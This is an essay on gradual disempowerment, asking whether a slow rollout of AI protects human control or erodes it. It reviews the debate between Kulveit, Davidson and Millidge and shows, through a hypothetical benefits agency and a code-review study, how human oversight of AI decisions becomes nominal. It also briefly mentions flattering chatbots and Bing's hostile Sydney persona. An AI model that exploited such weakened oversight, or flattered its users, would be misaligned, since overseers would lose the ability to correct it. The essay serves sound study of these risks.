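# Does a slow introduction of AI protect human control or wear it away?

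## What gradual disempowerment means, and what exactly would be slow

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through many small steps, with no sudden seizure of power by AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI had largely concentrated on people who deliberately misuse AI, for instance to build biological weapons, and on AI systems that abruptly turn on their makers to secure a decisive advantage. In the 2025 account, the loss of influence requires no plot. Firms, ministries and households hand first tasks and then decisions to AI systems because each handover benefits them, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

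Many people who fear advanced AI want it to arrive slowly. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready when it comes. Such plans reflect gradualism, the position that societies should deliberately spread the transition to advanced AI over many years or decades. A slower transition can help protect against a sudden takeover because it gives engineers longer to find the flaw that would cause one. It is less clear whether it protects against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control through ordinary decisions taken one at a time. Extra years might let people notice the drift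 and correct it, or they might just give it time to happen.

### Two kinds of influence and two degrees of loss

People deliberately steer large institutions by voting, regulating, striking and choosing what to buy, which is called explicit control. Institutions also tend to serve people because they depend on people's labour, taxes, skills and cooperation. This tendency is called implicit alignment.

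Kulveit and colleagues illustrate implicit alignment with coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly out of self-interest and without needing to care about her. She has money to pay them mainly because she also does work that somebody wants. This is implicit alignment, because she gets her coffee without having to campaign for it. If she stops buying from a café because it underpays its growers, she exercises explicit control. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit alignment the more important of the two, and harder to appreciate because no one has ever seen an economy without it.

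The same cup of coffee can illustrate two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, the drinker can still buy her coffee, perhaps more cheaply than before, with a state income or dividends, but she and everyone else have less influence over the economy. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, AI systems make more and more of the decisions about investment and supply, and growth serves ends that people did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. AI-run industries outbid farmers for land and energy, and first coffee, then staple food and housing, become unaffordable while the economy as a whole grows richer.

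People disagree about whether relative disempowerment alone would be a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think it would, because even if living standards never fell, humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources to the ends it chooses. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day be content to cede the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants. The profile warns instead about a handover that happens unintentionally and that few people would endorse. Its authors say they are very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

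*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence that humans have no realistic means of restoring. Dependence, temporary delegation and finite interruptions of control do not qualify. The paper scores effective human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) and estimates the likelihood of permanent loss separately. Two societies could both score 0.5 even if only one could still take its decisions back, and a slower transition might change the score or the likelihood without changing the other. Any such score also depends on a judgment about which forms of influence matter, and it does not show how influence is distributed among people.

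All of this could happen even if AI alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want, were excellent. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states, and they claim that these larger systems can drift from what people want even while every AI system follows its instructions.

The concept is still new and loosely defined, and recent papers disagree even on vocabulary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the debate over the phrase "loss of control" "diverse and divided", and points out that Kulveit and colleagues do not explicitly describe their scenario that way. For military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds that researchers still lack a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and warns that control may decrease too subtly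 to detect before people have ceded authority. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, uses a separate term, "situational disempowerment", for what happens to individual users, and treats the societal scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive. It also connects the two, arguing that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams win on efficiency while their output departs from what people working alone would value, important work will move away from those values too.

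### Four speeds

Talk of a slow or fast transition runs together at least four rates, which can move independently.

Capability pace is how fast the best AI systems improve, and AI 2040 and most proposals for delay aim to reduce it. Adoption pace is how fast organisations and people start using the AI that is available. Delegation pace is how fast they give AI systems the authority to decide or act, beyond using them for advice. Delegation can lag behind adoption. For example, all of an insurer's clerks might consult an AI system before settling a claim, which is complete adoption, but there is no delegation if the clerks still make every decision.

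The fourth rate is how fast legislatures, courts, regulators, unions, schools and other institutions change their rules and habits to fit what AI systems now do. Kulveit and colleagues write of "governance gaps" where AI advances faster than institutions adapt. An employer who hires a person takes on minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, but faces few equivalents when deploying an AI system. Until lawmakers respond, this difference gives employers a reason to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare habits to antibodies, which also develop slowly. They recall that societies took decades of painful experience to become wary of mass spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media.

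AI capability and delegation to AI can grow at very different rates, as two hypothetical welfare offices show. The first office installs a system that recommends whether to grant a claim, and delegation becomes nearly total by the third year although the system never improves. In the first year, caseworkers read the file and then look at the recommendation. In the second, they start with the recommendation and open the file only when something seems odd. By the third, the office has cut half its caseworkers, and the system grants and refuses claims by itself while a supervisor signs a weekly list. The second office receives a much better system every six months but has delegated no decisions, because the law requires a caseworker to decide and write down reasons before seeing any recommendation.

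The first office is plausible. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the same drift with one user and one adviser. A system that can only talk becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and the system's own outputs drive that rate. A safety check at launch can therefore establish that no single answer can do much harm, but the amount of harm an answer can do keeps changing after the check. In an older and larger case, the "flash crash" of 2010, stock-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes (Critch and Russell, 2023, *TASRA*). Those programs were crude compared with current AI, yet their owners had already given them the authority to trade. Control was lost only briefly, because people could step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

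A policy that slows only capability therefore does not limit the other three rates. Organisations would have longer to install existing systems and get used to obeying them, and regulators would have longer to catch up. Which effect is stronger depends on the gap between delegation and institutional adaptation, which a delay in research could narrow or widen.

Each of the four rates also differs from place to place. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the gradual scenarios partly on these grounds. In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), he expects AI to spread at several speeds at once and political systems to diverge in how they adopt it, so paths may branch or reverse rather than follow the one steady slide that the scenarios depict. He offers his historical parallels mainly as aids to thought, and they should carry no more weight than that,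 but his point about uneven spread does not depend on them.

### How long "gradual" lasts

In this literature, "gradual" means "without a sudden takeover" and doesn't imply a particular timescale. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the word to "slow takeoff", the term for AI going from human-level to far superhuman without an abrupt leap. A slow takeoff can still take only a few years, and he expects the same of gradual disempowerment.

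The estimates he collects support that, though all of them are informal guesses. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggested that the process could take perhaps five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner than that range implies. The researcher known as Davidad put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty. If those figures were right, at least five years would pass between losing the ability to recover and extinction, and many of those years might be comfortable. In 2024 Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

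Gradualism, by contrast, is a policy goal measured in years and decades. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the absence of a sudden jump in capability does not guarantee safety. They end by recommending, among other things, "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI", which is itself a call for restraint. They do not compare durations, so despite the shared root of "gradualism" and "gradual disempowerment", the paper is not an argument that a thirty-year transition would be worse than a five-year one. They leave open whether a transition several times longer than the one they had in mind would make the drift better or worse.

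### The idea before 2025

Concern about a slow loss of the future predates the current generation of AI. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted the ways humanity could lose its potential into four groups: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. One of the whimpers was a scenario in which evolutionary development erodes our potential or even our core values. He wrote that this might take a relatively long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether humanity enters a track that leads there inevitably, and that the process could be difficult or impossible to stop once it had begun. He therefore favoured early prevention, but not slowing all technology. He urged people to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he counted superintelligence among those worth having early because it would help to reduce other risks.

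Later writers attributed the erosion to markets and machines rather than to evolution in general. In 2016, Scott Alexander discussed groups of automated corporations that form self-sufficient sectors of the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that sudden disempowerment was unlikely. He expected machine learning to make people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and feared that this "could cause a slow-rolling catastrophe". A school system, for example, can measure test scores far more easily than understanding, and optimising harder for scores widens the gap between the two. But Christiano also expected sudden breakdowns, caused by patterns that emerge in training, seek to expand their own influence and come to dominate a system's behaviour.

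Critch and Russell turned the economic version into a story called the production web. Companies adopt software to help managers, who discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Within a few years, software and robots together can do almost any job. Living standards rise at first, and many people who lose their jobs get generous severance. Fully automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster, while companies that insist on keeping human workers can't compete on price. Eventually firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing form a loop that needs no input from anyone outside it. Auditors can make little sense of what the companies do because they lack records that a person could read. The firms no longer have a commercial reason to protect human welfare, and they deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The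 change is so gradual that people struggle to organise against it until they can no longer undo it. Critch and Russell wrote this fiction to show that a disaster could happen without any one party being responsible, and they don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

In 2024, Atoosa Kasirzadeh added the hypothesis that many smaller AI harms could accumulate until a triggering event brings collapse. A year later, Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to culture and the state, and argued that all three are vulnerable for the same reason, the dependence of institutions on people.

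### The opposing claims

The case for a slow transition is that societies correct their course by noticing harm, arguing about it, organising and passing laws, all of which takes time. Jedlička faults the gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the opposition that large changes usually provoke. That opposition might not form before a transition of a few years was over, but it would have repeated chances to win if the transition took several decades.

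The case against a slow introduction is that each added year brings more handovers to AI, which make sense to whoever makes them but leave people a little less necessary, and so less able to regain control by striking, voting or bargaining. A slow process may never produce the shock that would unite people against it. By the time everyone sees the loss, they may have given up the means to reverse it.

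## Why institutions may stop serving people once they no longer need them

The fear that people could give up those means without noticing rests on a theory of why institutions treat people tolerably well in the first place. Kulveit and colleagues published the theory in January 2025, and it appeared later that year as a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In plainer words than theirs, it has five premises and a conclusion:

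1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: what people do deliberately (explicit control) and the systems' need for human labour and thought (implicit alignment).
3. If the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
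4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. Therefore, if the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

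The argument draws a conclusion about what would probably happen from premises that are mostly about what might. This assumes that institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and that little else would keep them doing so once that need was gone.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the United States, household spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Firms therefore have to sell mostly to people, and to hire people to make what they sell. Earlier machines did not change this because each took over a narrow task such as weaving, washing or arithmetic. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may eventually both choose the task and do it. Wages would then shrink, households would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make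 what households want.

Workers may get little warning of this from their pay. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none is left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A worker early in such a transition could correctly conclude from her pay that AI had been good for her so far.

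Governments need people for money, force and administration. A government that relies on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy and skilled enough to earn. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI-run firms, it would lose much less revenue by neglecting schools. Even totalitarian governments need soldiers and police, who come from the population they help to control and can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce that need, and might let a government stop a protest before it began. Governments also need officials and judges, who use their own judgment when they apply the law. A ruler who could control AI systems might prefer them because they would not take bribes, build up rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

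A government that wants to halve the state pension today has to reckon with the next election, a strike by train drivers, resignations in the pensions ministry and police officers whose parents draw the pension. If AI systems did the work of all these people, only the election would remain. That might still be enough to stop the cut. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections could continue and that such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. But they worry that the government could then ignore or restrict the vote with few consequences for itself.

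The argument about culture is based on evolutionary theory. Beliefs and customs compete to spread, and until now they have spread only through people. A custom that ruins its followers therefore tends to disappear with them. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, dwindled to almost nothing. Once AI systems can write, pass on and respond to ideas themselves, an idea could keep spreading even if it ruined its human followers.

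Kulveit and colleagues give a small, odd example. In early 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine began to show a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's model Llama 3.1. The pattern did little harm, and people did much to spread it because they found it funny or alarming. But it shows that a cultural pattern can survive partly because machines reproduce it easily.

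### How loss in one system feeds loss in the others

These systems are supposed to correct one another. Parliaments regulate firms, and public opinion can turn out a government. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, the influence they have on one another can do harm just as effectively. For example, tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

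A freight company that replaces its drivers and dispatchers with AI might set off a similar chain of events. It spends part of the savings on lobbying for a rule that lets lorries run without a person on call. The drivers' union, which would have fought the rule, has lost most of its members and their dues. Local politicians accept the rule because they depend on the company for tax revenue. The company also pays for advertising that presents human drivers as a danger to children. After a few years most voters agree, and the next firm to automate meets less resistance. Money already buys advertising, media outlets and political campaigns, laws determine who may own and trade what, and attitudes affect how people vote and which careers they choose. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

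Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. For instance, a state that pays everyone an income gains leverage over those who depend on that income.

Tom Davidson, who has written in detail about the theory's weaknesses, asks why the three systems, which start out fairly good for people, wouldn't reinforce one another in staying good. The question is fair, because links between systems can amplify good influences as well as bad ones. Kulveit and colleagues answer that some incentives push all three systems in the same direction at once. Firms want to save on wages, governments are afraid of falling behind their rivals, and people who love an AI companion want others to stop looking down on it. A healthy state could probably rescue a damaged economy, but this would be much harder for a state that had replaced its own staff in the same decade and for the same reasons.

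### Do states serve people because they need them?

The main historical support comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) covers a thousand years of European history. To win wars, rulers needed soldiers, supplies and money from subjects who could hide their grain, dodge service or revolt. So rulers bargained with their subjects, and over time granted them rights and representation in return. Kulveit and colleagues extend this account to public schooling, which gave states skilled workers and motivated recruits. They also apply it to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

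Being needed has not always protected people, though. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge writes that feudal landlords took nearly all of the surplus their tenants produced, although they could not have lived without them. Tenants were plentiful and land was scarce, so a tenant who left had nowhere better to go. People gain from being needed only if they can also withhold what others need. This makes the theory more worrying in one respect, because a credible threat of replacement may be enough to strip workers of their bargaining power before anyone replaces them.

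Oil-exporting countries offer a partial test. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxes from its own people. According to the theory, citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, while the government uses its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. If the theory is right, countries that come to rely on oil should become less democratic or stay undemocratic.

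Scholars have argued about this for decades under the name "resource curse", a term that Michael Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, traces to 1993. Many studies compared countries and found less democracy where there was more resource wealth. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that such comparisons can't show causation. Oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as how their borders were drawn or who colonised them. Bad government can also cause reliance on oil, since a country that ruins its other industries becomes more dependent on oil without pumping any more of it.

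Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled data reaching back to 1800 and followed each country over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between countries. They found that growing dependence on resources was not associated with weaker democracy or with less complete transitions away from authoritarian rule. The published version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), also criticised the earlier studies for covering too few years.

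Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen then reexamined the same data and models. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) disputed the conclusion that there was no resource curse. In the article that followed, Andersen and Ross (2014) allowed that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but argued that oil hindered transitions to democracy after that. Their explanation is that in the 1970s, governments in developing countries took over oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. An average over two centuries would hide such a change.

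If Andersen and Ross are right, their result fits the rentier theory better than a simple correlation would, because the harm begins when the money reaches the government. But it concerns autocracies that fail to become democratic. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues also requires established democracies to decay, and the evidence for that is weaker. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But an oil state can do without only its taxpayers. It still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers, whom AI might also replace, so the effects of AI could be larger than those of oil. The history of oil therefore supports the direction of the argument for some states but is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

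### Ownership, and whom an aligned system serves

Even if states do serve people because they need them, Davidson doubts that people as a whole would lose control, because they would still own the capital. If nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of machines, data centres and land. Those owners are people, and they could have AI systems invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned wages, competition would push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, because companies can quickly make more copies of them. The AI systems would then have almost nothing left to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax away over half of it and give the money to people. But most people own little capital, so Davidson thinks rule by a few is much more likely than a loss of control by everyone.

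Davidson makes a similar point about politics. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies. If their AI systems were aligned, these leaders could get truthful advice and would learn that they were about to lose control. They are few enough to negotiate, and they would meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He finds it hard to see why they would keep competing until they had lost everything. He also objects to counting every handover as a loss, since a competent system that shares a person's aims may get her more of what she wants than deciding everything herself would.

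Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. In his reply, Kulveit uses it for an AI system that "does what the developer wants and approves" and resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems, but grants that it could not happen if "aligned" meant that a system carried out what humanity as a whole would want after long reflection. Davidson accepts the distinction, but even with systems aligned only in Kulveit's narrower sense, he worries far more about AI that seeks power than about gradual disempowerment.

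The narrower sense leaves open whom a system serves. Kulveit expects ministries and large companies to align their AI systems with the institution, and he thinks the person at the top often serves the institution more than she directs it. If a government's systems answered to the president personally, a republic would have become a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. If they answered to the state in general, officials might end up approving decisions that no person had really made. He compares this with the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from customs collectors of around the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but today the office collects it in his name.

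The comparison is flawed because English kings knew they were losing their powers. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs had good reason to give way peacefully. Davidson also asks why leaders who saw they were losing control wouldn't change their AI systems' goals, and why an AI system loyal to the state would neglect the state's duty to protect its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that leaders might see what was coming and accept it. They could be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI systems take over afterwards, and each leader who accepted this would put pressure on the others to do the same. This motive is possible, but nobody has shown that it would be strong enough to sway all of them.

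Kulveit replies that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so people who live on capital or state payments depend more on the state. Davidson points out that property already depends on the state completely. But people's ability to recover from a loss would change. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. If AI systems did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

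Davidson expects people with money to keep influencing culture through what they pay to read and watch. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what people want to pay for, and that people can influence culture without being rich. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan who affect right-wing political debate in the United States by running anonymous social media accounts for small payments.

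Davidson also tried to build the best version of the theory himself. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies stop offering ones that tell unwelcome truths. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. He found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He guesses that a future where the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses control is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is one researcher's guess after a couple of days with the paper, but nobody has offered a better-founded estimate for the opposing view.

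### The landed aristocracy

When the industrial revolution began, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and ran its politics. They looked well placed to own the new economy too, because factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment. But within one or two centuries they had become minor players in most industrial countries, including England, where the decline was largely peaceful. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's account of this decline as evidence that owning capital won't keep people in control.

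Millidge attributes the aristocrats' decline partly to the fact that their wealth was in land, which gave steady but modest returns, while factories were riskier and returned much more. Landowners who wanted to sell their fields and invest in industry had little chance to share in much of its growth, because it happened in firms that started with a small loan and then reinvested their own profits. Landlords also couldn't charge industrialists what a site was worth to them. They knew what a field would earn growing wheat but not what it would earn as a cotton mill, so the mill owner kept the difference. Even investors who owned part of a mill had little say in how its managers ran it, and Millidge expects owners to have even less control when AI systems manage firms that no shareholder understands.

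Millidge's central point is that established owners' wealth can keep growing while their share of the economy approaches zero. Suppose that in each round of investment and growth, the original owners lose a fraction *l* of their share to newcomers. After *n* rounds they hold (1 − *l*)ⁿ of the economy. Their share halves in about 69 rounds if *l* is 1%, and falls below 1% after seven rounds if *l* is 50%. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of the new value in a modern economy, though he gives no data for this.

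*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* relies on the claim that human owners will lose their capital. One reader argued in a comment that good enough alignment would prevent this, as if aristocrats who owned a certain percentage of the capital in 1780 had also had that percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. An argument from the blog No Set Gauge, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, leads to a similar result. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, and shares of wealth stay as they are today. People would keep their capital, but those who began with none would never acquire any.

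Defenders of the theory reply that the barriers to investing are often legal. At the time of the exchange with Davidson, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, no matter how good their advice was. But such rules would also apply to most AI systems, so they better explain why insiders would pull ahead of other people than why AI systems would pull ahead of everyone.

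Another objection accepts that people's share would shrink but denies that this has to hurt them. Millidge himself thinks many descendants of aristocrats are probably no worse off than they would have been without the industrial revolution. They have modern medicine and cheap travel, and he would rather be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. Commenters on his essay added that some aristocrats became industrialists and prospered, and that many of their heirs are still rich. In the commenters' view, aristocrats had their own lives to lead and no obligation to defend the dominance of their class. By the same reasoning, people might sensibly accept a smaller share of a much larger economy. Some who argue this way add that advanced AI systems may deserve a share too.

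The heirs who are still rich are the easiest to find. Others lost their land, and sometimes their lives, to revolution, conquest or land reform. Nobles made up perhaps 7 or 8% of Spain's population in the eighteenth century, and most of their descendants do not live on rents.

Unlike people who might lose power to AI systems, the aristocrats lost it to other people, who needed the same food, water and air, and in countries that still depended on their citizens' work. A bankrupt lord could still vote, take a job and rely on the courts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why those protections exist, people who lost their position to AI systems could not count on them. Millidge is more hopeful about the medium term. He expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and welfare states to share out part of the surplus, but he thinks long-run survival would depend on how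 far AI systems and people compete for the same resources. The aristocracy is therefore a good example of relative disempowerment, but a poor guide to whether humans' loss of power to AI would stay relative.

### What the argument implies about pace

The six claims concern how much of the work, tax revenue, soldiering and conversation still comes from people, not how long the transition takes. Under this argument, a country where AI does 80% of the work is in the same position whether it got there in five years or fifty. Millidge calculates the dilution by rounds of growth, and faster growth fits more rounds into a decade. He expects the dilution to take many decades or even centuries if AI develops slowly. Slower growth would delay the loss but not reduce it.

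When Kulveit and colleagues do discuss speed, they treat rapid change as the danger, because regulators fall behind and harmful ideas spread before people learn to recognise them. A critic of gradualism has to add a premise about the effect of time itself to conclude that a slower transition is worse.

A long period in which AI only partly replaces people may do damage of its own. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and students stop learning it, which makes the takeover more likely and more necessary. Suppose hospitals expect AI to read all X-rays eventually, so they stop training radiologists. After a three-year transition, almost every radiologist would still be there to check the results or take the work back, but after a thirty-year transition most would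 have retired.

A slow transition could also go further than a fast one, because people who would have stopped a sudden change may accept the same change in small steps, especially if their wages rise during the first half of it.

Either effect would also have to outweigh what people gain from the extra time. Davidson thinks a slow loss of control is easier to deal with than a coup, because people can study it as it happens and respond with better knowledge than they have now. He adds that companies could use millions of AI systems to work on alignment during those years, so the half-aligned systems that the theory relies on might not stay half-aligned for long. Whether slower is worse therefore depends on whether skills and the will to resist fade faster than laws and technology improve, and neither rate can be worked out from the claim that institutions serve people because they need them.

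## How human oversight becomes nominal one handover at a time

The people best placed to keep those skills are the ones whose job is to check what AI systems decide. Governments rely on them heavily. According to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on AI in government. But a person can be in the loop and have no effect on what comes out of it. Oversight is nominal if it exists on paper but can no longer detect or reverse a bad decision. To be effective, it has to meet five conditions:

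- **Information.** The reviewer can see the facts of the case, and more than the AI system's summary of them.
- **Competence.** She can tell a good decision from a bad one without the system's help.
- **Time.** She has long enough to use the information.
- **Authority to refuse.** She can reject a decision without asking permission or damaging her career.
- **A workable alternative.** If she refuses, someone or something else can do the work.

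Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign to them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. Green thinks such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the reviewer as protection. An agency can also escape a rule against "solely automated" decisions by adding a person who approves whatever the algorithm produces. Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can oversee a particular system before adopting it.

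Green's criticism applies to oversight that was weak from the start. Oversight can also start strong and weaken through a series of changes that each look like ordinary management.

### Five stages in a benefits agency

A hypothetical agency receives 3,600 disability claims a day. A caseworker needs an hour to decide one and has six hours a day for casework, so the agency employs 600 caseworkers. This example will show what happens to human attention as the agency hands more of the work to AI.

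At first, AI only summarises each file and recommends an award or a refusal, and the caseworker decides. If this cuts her time per file to 40 minutes, 400 caseworkers can do the work of 600. All five conditions still hold, although she gets less practice at finding the important facts in a file and may start to read it for reasons to agree with the AI. Going back would be fairly easy, because the agency would have to hire only 200 people and the 400 experienced caseworkers could train them.

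Next, AI drafts the decision and a person signs it. The agency tries this with five reviewers and 100 claims a day. Each reviewer has six hours a day, which allows 18 minutes a claim, long enough to read most files and telephone a doctor if something doesn't fit. The trial goes well. To extend it to all 3,600 claims a day at 18 minutes each, the agency would need 180 reviewers. If it keeps only the original five, they have 30 seconds a claim.

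Few managers would make that cut all at once. But going from 180 reviewers to 150 removes only three minutes per claim, and if complaints don't rise, going from 150 to 120 removes another three. The condition lost at this stage is time, and reviewers lose some of their authority with it. At 30 seconds a claim, a reviewer who spends 18 minutes on one suspicious draft uses up the time for 36. Green told the *Financial Times* that real overseers also work to tight schedules and have many cases to get through (reported in Ford School, 2025). The agency has saved almost all of its casework salaries. To reverse the change properly, it would have to recruit at least 175 reviewers, and most of its former caseworkers have found other jobs.

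The agency may then admit that a 30-second signature achieves nothing and have people check a sample instead. The five reviewers get 100 randomly chosen claims a day between them, with 18 minutes for each. The other 3,500 decisions go out without anyone reading them, and claimants get an answer within minutes instead of weeks. Sampling is much better than signing everything for estimating how often the system is wrong overall, but it is a poor way to find rare mistakes. Suppose the system wrongly refuses everyone with an uncommon illness that appears in one claim in 1,000. It refuses three or four such people a day, but the sample includes one of them only about every ten working days, and a reviewer could easily take it for a one-off. By the time the reviewers have seen five, the system has refused about 180.

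With sampling, nobody at the agency knows what is in the claims outside the sample. Sampling also makes reversal harder, because the agency would have to deal with past decisions as well as future ones. After a year of 220 working days, it would have sent out 770,000 unread decisions.

A second AI system could close this gap by reading every draft and passing the 100 most doubtful ones to the reviewers. If the first system makes 36 mistakes a day and the second catches nine in ten, only three or four get through. This works if the two systems fail for different reasons. If half of the mistakes have causes that both systems share, the second system misses all 18 of those and about two of the others, so about 20 get through. The reviewers cannot tell which situation they are in, because they see only the drafts the second system sends them. The agency could find out by also keeping the random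 sample, but the sample is an obvious thing to cut once a machine is checking every draft.

Once one AI system checks another, the agency also loses the competence to judge claims itself. Staff no longer decide ordinary claims, so a new reviewer learns what a correct decision looks like from decisions the systems wrote. To reverse the handover, the agency would need people who can judge both systems, and it would have to find them among its retired staff.

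In the end, people keep only the formal power to stop the system. AI drafts decisions, checks them and answers complaints, and the director can switch it all off by signing an order. Suppose she has good reason to sign. If the five remaining reviewers can still decide a claim in an hour, they get through 30 a day while 3,600 arrive. After 20 working days, more than 70,000 people are waiting for money they may need for rent. Almost any fault in the system would do less harm than stopping it, so the director doesn't sign. She may still have full legal authority to refuse, but it is useless without a workable alternative. To restore one, the agency would need to rebuild a workforce of 600 with almost nobody left who has done the job.

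### Review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies record every change to their code and who reviewed it, so researchers can observe some of these stages directly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of changes they completed, using AI. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

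Another developer normally reviewed each change before it joined the shared code, much as the agency's reviewers sign a draft decision. The company had 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
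| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but came to approve roughly twice as many as before without comment. Her capacity for careful review stayed the same while the number of changes grew. If the company had 3.1 times as many changes and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI review and approve some changes without waiting for a person.

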